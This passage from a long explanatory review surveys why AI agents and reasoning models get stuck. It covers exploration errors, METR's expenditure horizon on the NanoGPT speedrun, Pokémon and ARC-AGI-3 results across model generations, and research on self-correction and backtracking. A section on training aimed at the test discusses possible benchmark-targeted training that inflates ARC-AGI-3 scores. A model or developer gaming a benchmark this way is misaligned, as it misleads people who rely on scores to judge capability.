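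Across 13 models, the exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 95% of the variation in success, and the exploitation error rate for less than 1%. Stronger reasoning models did better, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal every time. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 63% of runs. When the scaffold gave it a running summary of the cells it had visited and the items that were ready, its success rate rose to 93%, although the summary contained no new information. Much of GPT-4.1's poor exploration therefore came from failing to keep track of what it had already seen.

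An agent can't activate a goal it hasn't found, so the design partly guarantees the link between exploration and success. By contrast, when agents searched for answers online in *SearchAuditor*, only 23% of failures were cases where the agent had never retrieved the decisive evidence. In 25% of failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the material the agent had retrieved, usually by the time of the decisive error.

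More searching also shifted failures from finding evidence to later steps in the task. A typical failed run used between 5 and 75 tool calls, depending on the agent. Missing evidence caused 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that searched least, but 16% to 19% among those that searched most. More than half of the failures in the latter group came from mishandling possible answers or ignoring a condition in the question.

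*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and sorts the recurring problems into six groups. Five concern the agents: faulty tool calls, plans that break some of their constraints, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, and unsafe actions. The sixth is unreliable measurement. Loops fall mainly under decline over long tasks. In one of the reviewed studies, web agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short tasks but less than 10% of the time when the same tasks came after a long history, mostly because they lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. In another, coding agents reread files and repeated tool calls that had already failed.

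The review also describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent deep into a task can't detect and undo an early error, so everything that follows depends on it. This matches the persistent assumptions that Laban and colleagues found. The review is good evidence that these failures recur, but it is a narrative summary that includes work on models as old as GPT-4, so it isn't a reliable guide to how often they occur in the newest models.

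### Ahead on small budgets, behind on large ones

An agent can plateau without making any obvious mistake. RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning research problems, and PaperBench (2025), in which agents try to reproduce published AI research, both compared agents with people at different budgets. Agents did better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones.

In July 2026 METR proposed using that crossover as a measure, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a human expert would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress than the expert on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

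METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two leading contestants estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six improvements that together cut the time by 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. After considering estimates by a language model as well, METR settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

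Six models then started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 and five days per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve on it, but training times vary by chance, and the gains disappeared when METR measured the programs again. Both models had horizons of about $0. GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, about $3,300.

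The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The two models change places in the first row. The true human cost is probably higher than $2,500, because the contestants' estimates left out the published research they had drawn on and the time they spent discussing ideas. The agents' costs could also fall, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most bills and METR thinks its setup was wasteful. All of the dollar figures are less certain than the difference between no real gain and some gain.

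The newer models kept improving, but their gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget bought about the same improvement. Going from $4,000 to $8,000 therefore helps about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000, but costs four times as much. METR assumes that people's gains rise in proportion to spending, and linear growth always overtakes logarithmic growth eventually.

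### Why a second run does not double the gain

If an agent can beat a human at a budget of $1,000, running it twice might seem as good as spending $2,000 on the human. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it isn't. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree. The agent is a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the lower branches, while a human picks more slowly but can reach every apple. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share left on the tree is

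λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the human and the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only the human can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and each $1,000 run picks 90% of the low ones that remain. The human picks 20% of everything that remains for each $1,000. Starting from a full tree, each would have picked:

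| Total spent | Agent alone | Human alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 36% | 20% |
| $2,000 | 39.6% | 36% |
| $3,000 | 40% | 49% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 67% |

The agent's second run adds only a tenth as much as its first. The two curves cross at about $2,300, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. A buyer who can use both should switch to the human much sooner, after spending about $800 on the agent, because each dollar after that buys more from the human.

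The horizon also depends on who worked on the problem before. Earlier human work removes high and low apples in equal proportion, so it leaves the horizon unchanged. But after one $1,000 agent run, the remaining low apples make up only 4% of the original crop, and a further run would do worse than the human from the first dollar. The speedrun record that METR started from already included some improvements by AI, which probably shortened the horizons METR found.

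A new AI model that can reach 60% of the apples quickly picks most of the extra 20%, then plateaus too. The apple-picking model therefore predicts a burst of progress with each release, followed by a slowdown. Cunningham and Shetty still expect total progress to look smooth, because releases are frequent and people also use AI to assist their own work.

Examples from early 2026 fit this account. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set up an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days. About 20 of them helped, cutting training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes himself, but they were mostly adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements by AI saved about 1% each, while Muon, a new training method devised by a person, saved 21%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Muon dates from 2024, when large savings were easier to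 find.

The model simplifies by assuming that finding one improvement doesn't make others easier to find, and that thinking, not computing power for experiments, limits progress. It is also hard to calibrate. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could contribute about a week of professional work in March 2026, and in another they estimate about a month.

### Do newer models get stuck less, or later?

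On the NanoGPT speedrun, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, plateaued almost immediately, while the later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still finding improvements after thousands of dollars of spending. METR has not reported results on the same test for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Models also differ greatly in how many steps they can complete accurately. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of numbers to add in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models were released within a few months of one another, so release date alone doesn't explain the gaps. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, METR attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to better reliability and recovery from errors. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*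 (2025) found that models with stronger language and reasoning skills tended to explore better.

*Aegis* (2025) does not necessarily contradict this, although it found that failures to gather necessary information made up a similar share of all failures for GPT-4.1 (30%), GPT-4.1 mini (27%) and the reasoning model o3 (29%). A model that halved every kind of failure would have the same shares as before. Mistaking the current folder for another accounted for a smaller share of o3's failures on file tasks (10%) than of GPT-4.1's (23%) or GPT-4.1 mini's (29%).

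A model can also appear to have overcome the problem because the test is too easy. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) argues that models which search unsystematically can do well on small problems, but that their success falls exponentially as problems grow. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores on Park and colleagues' grids, but the largest grid had only eight items to find, so both models may still have a weakness that would show on larger ones.

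Users may notice less improvement than the tests show, because they give better models longer jobs. Suppose an older agent has a 1% chance of getting stuck at each action. On jobs of 50 actions, it gets stuck 39% of the time. A newer agent with a fifth of that risk per action gets stuck on 63% of jobs that take 500 actions. The early testers who saw GPT-6.2 fall into unproductive loops could therefore be right even if the model gets stuck far less often than its predecessors on the same work.

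## Long games and unfamiliar puzzles: the same test across model generations

Games are a good way to check whether newer models get stuck less, because the game stays the same while the models change. Several generations of language models have played Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3. Pokémon is a long adventure game that their training data covers extensively, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover.

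### Pokémon, from the first house to the final battle

In Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical Game Boy games, the player explores towns and caves, wins badges from eight gym leaders and finally has to beat a group of champions. Few mistakes end the game, so an agent that can't find the way out of a cave may wander there for days.

Hershey, an Anthropic employee, began working on an agent to play Pokémon Red around June 2024. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, early on it was a big deal when Claude left the player's home and found Professor Oak, which happens near the start of the game. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, Anthropic compared it with earlier Sonnet models. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house, while 3.7 Sonnet won three badges. The scaffold gave it a simple memory, images of the screen, and tools for pressing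 buttons and moving around. It still got badly stuck on the public livestream, where it spent nearly 80 hours in one cave, Mt. Moon, before it found the ladder out, as Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* reported.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model. The main story takes a person about 26 hours. PC Gamer attributes part of the delay to the model's fixation on finding Tea, an item that exists in a remake but not in the original game.

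Joel Zhang, an independent developer, ran the Gemini livestream with a scaffold that gave the model more help than Anthropic's did. It turned some of what was on the screen into text. Every 25 turns, a second Gemini agent criticised the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the project's FAQ, explains that these suggestions came from Gemini's training data, not from a published guide, and were often wrong. Zhang also changed the scaffold during the run as difficulties arose. A second run took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first, but it used a newer version of Gemini and a more developed scaffold.

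These differences prevent a direct comparison with Claude. After about 68,000 actions, Gemini was nearly twice as far into the game as Claude was after about 215,000, but *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* concludes that this doesn't show which model plays better. *Orak* (2025), a video game benchmark, provides a fairer comparison because it ran the models on Pokémon Red in the same setup. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83, DeepSeek-R1 75, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 and GPT-4o 39. Gemini was still ahead, but by less than the livestreams suggested. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored zero, so a chain of thought alone was not enough to do well.

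By 2026 models could finish a Pokémon game with much less help. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a scaffold that showed it only the screen. Anthropic announced the same result for Claude Fable 5, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Anthropic's description of the scaffold as "minimal, vision-only". Models still got stuck in loops, though. Gemini 3 Pro also completed a Pokémon game, but the technology news site Quantum Zeitgeist reports that it lost hours in a loop and often overlooked hints from characters.

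Progress therefore came in several stages: leaving the house, winning three badges, finishing the game with a lot of help, and finishing it with little. The runs can't show how big each stage was, because the models, the scaffolds and sometimes the games all changed.

### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

GPT-5.6 Sol finished FireRed but initially scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds reasoning tests, designed the benchmark so that knowledge of existing games would be little help. The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for a competition. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, and nobody explains the rules or the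 goal.

In the public game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching a certain marker rotates the symbol. The player has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once. The first level of every game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

For each completed level, the score is

(h ÷ a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number taken by the median person who completed the level. Thinking and tool calls don't count as actions. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. Playing faster than the person earns a small bonus, up to a cap. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

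A middling score can therefore mean different things. In a game with six levels, an agent that plays the first three as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 29% (6 ÷ 21). An agent that completes all six with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. Squaring also exaggerates improvement. If an agent that needed three times as many actions as a person comes to need only as many, it is three times as efficient, but its score is nine times as high.

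When ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. People completed 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%, according to the results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten players finished one game, but only two of twelve finished another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is far above average human performance.

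### From under 1% to 79% in less than eight months

These are scores on the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, using games that are not public:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | around June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% |
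| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% |

Mowshowitz gives the last two scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The others come from ARC Prize.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose in several steps, but the largest came close together, taking it from 8% to 63% in eight weeks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. GPT-6 Astra added the most points, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls it "a noticeable step-function change". The change looks most sudden when only OpenAI's models are compared, because they went from 7.8% to 62.7% in one generation, without Opus 5 as an intermediate step.

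The steps look more even when measured by the odds of success, the measure used earlier for FrontierMath. If the score is treated as a success rate, GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied the previous best odds by 5.5, Opus 5 by 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by 3.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's step was the largest on this measure, although it added only six points.

Performance within each game also shows a threshold effect. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. All the games require exploration, inference and planning, so models may reach the thresholds of many games at about the same time, which would make the average score rise steeply.

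### Memory and the setup

The standard setup makes it hard for a model to retain what it has worked out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the setup deletes the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still has access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the context exceeds 175,000 characters, the setup also drops the oldest messages.

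OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarises them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize replied that a common approach without provider-specific settings ensures fair comparisons, according to The Decoder. In September it began to report a second result as well, from a setup called the Provider Adapter that lets models use their own company's memory features. GPT-6 Astra did far better with it:

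| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra thinking made a big difference on the standard setup and almost none on the other, probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to work the game out again on every turn, and more thinking makes up for some of the loss. This doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra also used the Provider Adapter when it scored 100% in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% without naming the setup. Its entries for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 are Provider Adapter scores, so these two probably are as well.

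The models themselves must have improved too, because better memory features can't explain the whole rise. Scores on the standard setup also went from 0.5% to 79%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a small change to that setup, a new prompt that invites models to carry notes forward, which may have helped some of them. But even with retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% on the harder ones.

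### Working out the rules

Early on, the models mostly failed to turn observations into rules. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records, with help from coding agents, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned how to rotate a container by its fourth action, and by its sixth it had seen another action dip the container in paint. It never formed a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it.

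Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated LS20 as Breakout, a game about bouncing a ball against bricks, and scored zero. Winning a level could also reinforce a mistake. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the error didn't matter, but Opus kept a version of the theory on the second level and never recovered, a fixation much like Gemini's search for Tea.

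Four months later, GPT-6 Astra kept precise notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. With the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Some older models could also work out the rules if the scaffold made them test their theories. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models write each theory as a program that predicts what every action will do. The scaffold checks the program against all past moves, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan at the first wrong prediction. On the public games, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1% and 20% with ARC Prize's basic setup and between 86% and 99% with Schema.

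Zeng and colleagues then removed one part at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Theory in ordinary prose | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Stopping after a wrong prediction mattered most. In LS20, an agent that didn't stop assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations, carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that something was wrong, and ran out of energy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models already had the ability to understand unfamiliar games but needed the right scaffold to use it.

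ARC Prize is wary of such results because people who have seen the public games can build a scaffold to suit those games. In its own tests, a custom scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another. However, Schema also helped on DiG-bench, a separate set of hidden-rule games, where GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of 21 games with Schema and 11 without it.

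### Training aimed at the test

Companies could also have raised scores by training on similar games. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so memorising the public games should help little, but practice on thousands of computer-generated imitations might still help. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used the number code for colours from those tests, although the prompt never mentioned it.

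The timing fits this explanation. According to Zeng and colleagues, no model whose training data ended before ARC-AGI-3 became public has scored above 30% on the basic setup. But later models are also better in general, so the cutoff alone is weak evidence. Preparing for the test can produce high scores. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.6%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

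ARC Prize regards GPT-6 Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation, though not as human-level general intelligence. Its analysis doesn't test whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. DiG-bench offers a partial check, because it came out in August 2026, shortly before GPT-6 Astra, leaving little time to train for it. At maximum effort and without Schema, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games. This result is hard to explain by training for ARC-AGI-3 alone, because DiG-bench presents its games as short strings of text instead of ARC-AGI-3's coloured grids. However, broader training on puzzle games could have helped with both.

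## Changing approach while reasoning

In a game, an agent can learn that its theory is wrong when a move has an unexpected result. A model that is still reasoning gets no such signal, so to drop a bad line of thought it has to find the fault in its own text. In 2023, models did this poorly even when users asked them to. Reasoning models now do it without being asked, but they still abandon good ideas, persist with bad ones and miss many of their own mistakes.

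### Second looks in 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers without outside help. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for mistakes, and answered again with the review in its context. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

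| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

GPT-4 was tested on only 200 of the GSM8K questions, so its drop there amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is much too large to be chance. The wrong options on that test are often loosely related to the question, and asking the model to look for problems may have led it to choose one of them.

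Earlier studies had reported large gains from similar reviews, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Under those conditions, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%. Independent attempts worked better than discussion. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems, using nine responses per problem, they scored 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

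### Why good models gain little from a review

A review repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the net effect as

change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH,

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a review repairs half of the wrong answers and spoils 4% of the right ones. A model that starts at 50% gains 23 points, but a model that starts at 95% loses 1.3 points, because it has so many right answers to spoil. At 95%, R has to be more than 19 times H for the review to help at all.

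Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable parameters. A second pass lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Some models improved a lot. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17% to 43%, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones.

Part of a gain like that can come from a poor first attempt. Huang and colleagues found an example in a constrained writing task, where reviews had raised the score from 44% to 67%. The review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When the first prompt included those instructions too, the first attempt scored 82%, and reviews lowered the score to 75%.

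Reviewing an answer helps more when checking it is easier than finding it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles in which they had to set each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions held. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a solution can be checked by going through the conditions one by one. A review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than about 2% of its answers from right to wrong.

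On multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. It also did worse at the word game Codenames, where it changed its clue on about 99% of turns. The title of the 2023 paper is therefore no longer true in general, but the paper's explanation that a review helps only if the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones still fits.

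### How training rewards going back

Reasoning models revise their work inside the chain of thought, before they commit to an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how they can learn this without anyone showing them how. DeepSeek took the pretrained model behind V3 and trained a forerunner of R1, called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem whose answer software can check.
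2. Each solution scores points for a correct final answer and for using the required format. The reasoning itself earns and loses nothing.
3. Training compares each score with the others in the group: advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation.
4. Training then makes the text of solutions with a positive advantage more probable, and the text of the others less probable.

If all 16 solutions use the right format and four have the right answer, those four get an advantage of +1.7 and the other twelve get −0.6. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

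Suppose a model makes the same mistake in two solutions to a problem, but goes back and corrects it in only one, which then reaches the right answer. Only that solution is rewarded, and training reinforces all of its text, including the passage where the model changed course. Over many problems, the model checks its work and backtracks more often because these steps tend to appear in solutions that succeed.

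During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew steadily longer. At one point, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Accuracy and length also jumped at step 8,200 of 10,400, because DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum length of a solution.

### What a model needs before training

The same training can work well on one model and poorly on another. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, showed this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One of their puzzles asks for 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. If every number has to be used once, a solution with a backtrack could go like this:

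1. 30 + 4 = 34, which is close to 32.
2. That leaves 25 and 3, and no way of combining them with 34 gives 32.
3. Go back to the original four numbers.
4. 32 is 8 × 4, so try to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3.
5. 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32.

A model that never goes back is stuck with 34 and gives a wrong answer.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of about three billion parameters with identical reinforcement learning, and both started with similarly low scores. Qwen-2.5-3B began writing longer and more accurate answers after about 30 training steps and finished at about 60%, while Llama-3.2-3B reached only 30%. Even before training, Qwen checked its work, backtracked, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target (as in step 4 above) more often than Llama did.

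To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on worked examples that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen, even when all the worked examples ended in wrong answers, so it had learned the habits rather than the solutions. It stayed at 30–35% when the examples were filled with meaningless placeholder text, which rules out longer output as the explanation.

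These worked examples came from Countdown itself, so they might have taught Llama something specific to the game. The researchers also pretrained Llama further on general mathematical text rich in the same habits, and it again caught up with Qwen. The models were tiny by current standards, but the experiment changed one thing at a time, so it is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking only if the model sometimes backtracks already.

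Models can backtrack without showing it in the text. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. In 32% of cases, these models settled on one answer and then reversed it, and their accuracy was 34% higher in those cases.

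### Switching too soon

Training that rewards backtracking can also make models backtrack too readily. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, use "underthinking" to describe a model leaving a promising line of thought too early. In the reasoning models they studied, wrong answers contained about five times as many switches between lines of thought as right ones and used about three times as many tokens.

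Hard problems lead to more switches and more wrong answers, so this comparison alone doesn't show that switching does harm. Wang and colleagues therefore had other models judge whether each abandoned thought could have led to the correct answer. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one that could. They used these judgements to define an underthinking score, the average over wrong answers of

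1 − (tokens up to the end of the first promising thought ÷ all tokens).

An answer with no promising thought scores zero. In one case the model used 7,681 tokens on 25 thoughts, although the first, which ended after 411 tokens, could have worked. That answer's score is 1 − 411 ÷ 7,681, or about 0.95.

The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges wrongly approved about 18% of bad thoughts in a check. If such errors are independent, the judges have an 87% chance of approving at least one thought in an answer with ten bad thoughts and no good ones.

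Discouraging early switches provides separate evidence that they can lower accuracy. A model calculates its token probabilities from raw scores. Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the raw scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought, which cuts the odds of those words to about one-twentieth. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, improved from 38.3% to 44.1% on AIME 2024 without retraining. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point, from 73.8% to 74.8%, so premature switching had lowered the stronger model's score only slightly. Asking R1 in the prompt to finish every idea didn't help.

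Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, repeated the diagnosis on three kinds of puzzle, where software can work out whether an abandoned line of reasoning could still have succeeded. Half of the switches marked by words like "alternatively" left a line that could no longer succeed. Penalising such words therefore suppresses good switches about as often as bad ones. When their model, Qwen3-8B, left a good line, it typically used about a fifth of its tokens elsewhere, but this hardly affected its chance of a wrong answer, because it usually came back or found another route.

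Abandoning a finished solution was a more serious problem. In a sixth to a third of the failed attempts, the model reached a complete, correct answer and then kept searching. Li and colleagues' counts are also rough, since expert reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps their method flagged as underthinking.

Underthinking thus still occurs in 2026, but it mostly wastes effort, at least in this small model. Newer remedies are more selective. *SteadyThought* (2026) makes the model continue the earlier thought until it reaches an answer, and uses the results to discourage switching only where continuing it would have been better.

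### Persisting too long

*Graph of States* (2026) describes the opposite failure. A model suspects an ankle fracture, and an X-ray rules it out. Instead of considering soft-tissue damage, the model keeps its original idea by suggesting a fracture too small for X-rays to show, which is almost impossible to disprove.

More capable models aren't necessarily more likely to backtrack. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo moves in spatial puzzles. The stronger models rarely undid moves or questioned their first decisions, and the two best scored lower when undoing was allowed. Weaker models backtracked often and finished more puzzles as a result.

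A model can sometimes correct a failed chain of reasoning by trying again from an earlier step. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) had the model continue failed chains several times from the last valid step. In some cases at least one continuation reached the right answer, which means the model had the necessary ability but had made a mistake the first time. In others every continuation failed. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains the model by starting it partway through failed attempts, so it can score only by recovering from them.

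Whether a model persists or switches can also depend on factors unrelated to the problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models that had learned both straightforward and backtracking styles from other models' solutions. Changing the first word of the reasoning, for example to "Let" or "To", could switch the style and greatly change accuracy on the same question. The models sometimes worked straight through problems that needed checking or checked at length when it was unnecessary.

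### Missing one's own mistakes

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because nothing prompts it to check its work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest case, a model may correct "1 + 1 = 3" when it appears in the user's message, but end its turn without comment when it appears in its own reply.

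Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

The likely cause is the material that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, which consists mostly of polished answers. In several widely used collections, the typical example contains no correcting words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 and 170 such words. Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot was 76% smaller after training on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

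Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. With its optional reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B scored 12%, which rose to 87% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning mode on, it scored 84%. The model could therefore correct these errors. However, every answer in the test was wrong, so reconsidering could do no harm. In ordinary use, a model that reconsidered everything would also change some right answers to wrong ones, as Zhang's formula shows.

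The errors were also planted. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes to them as a user's, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models could have caught at least this share of their own errors, but the result suggests that lack of ability still explains many failures.

Reasoning training also hasn't taught models to check their own work reliably. In Li and colleagues' puzzles, Qwen3-8B's checks caught fewer than a third of the steps that contradicted what it had already established. Attempts containing such a step had nearly three times the odds of ending in a wrong answer. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't measure how often the newest models make the same mistake.

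### Does training create the ability or draw it out?

If one added word can make a model correct itself, reinforcement learning may only be drawing out an ability the model learned in pretraining. Researchers usually investigate this by giving the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, many attempts at each problem. Repeated attempts can reveal even a rare ability. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on one attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

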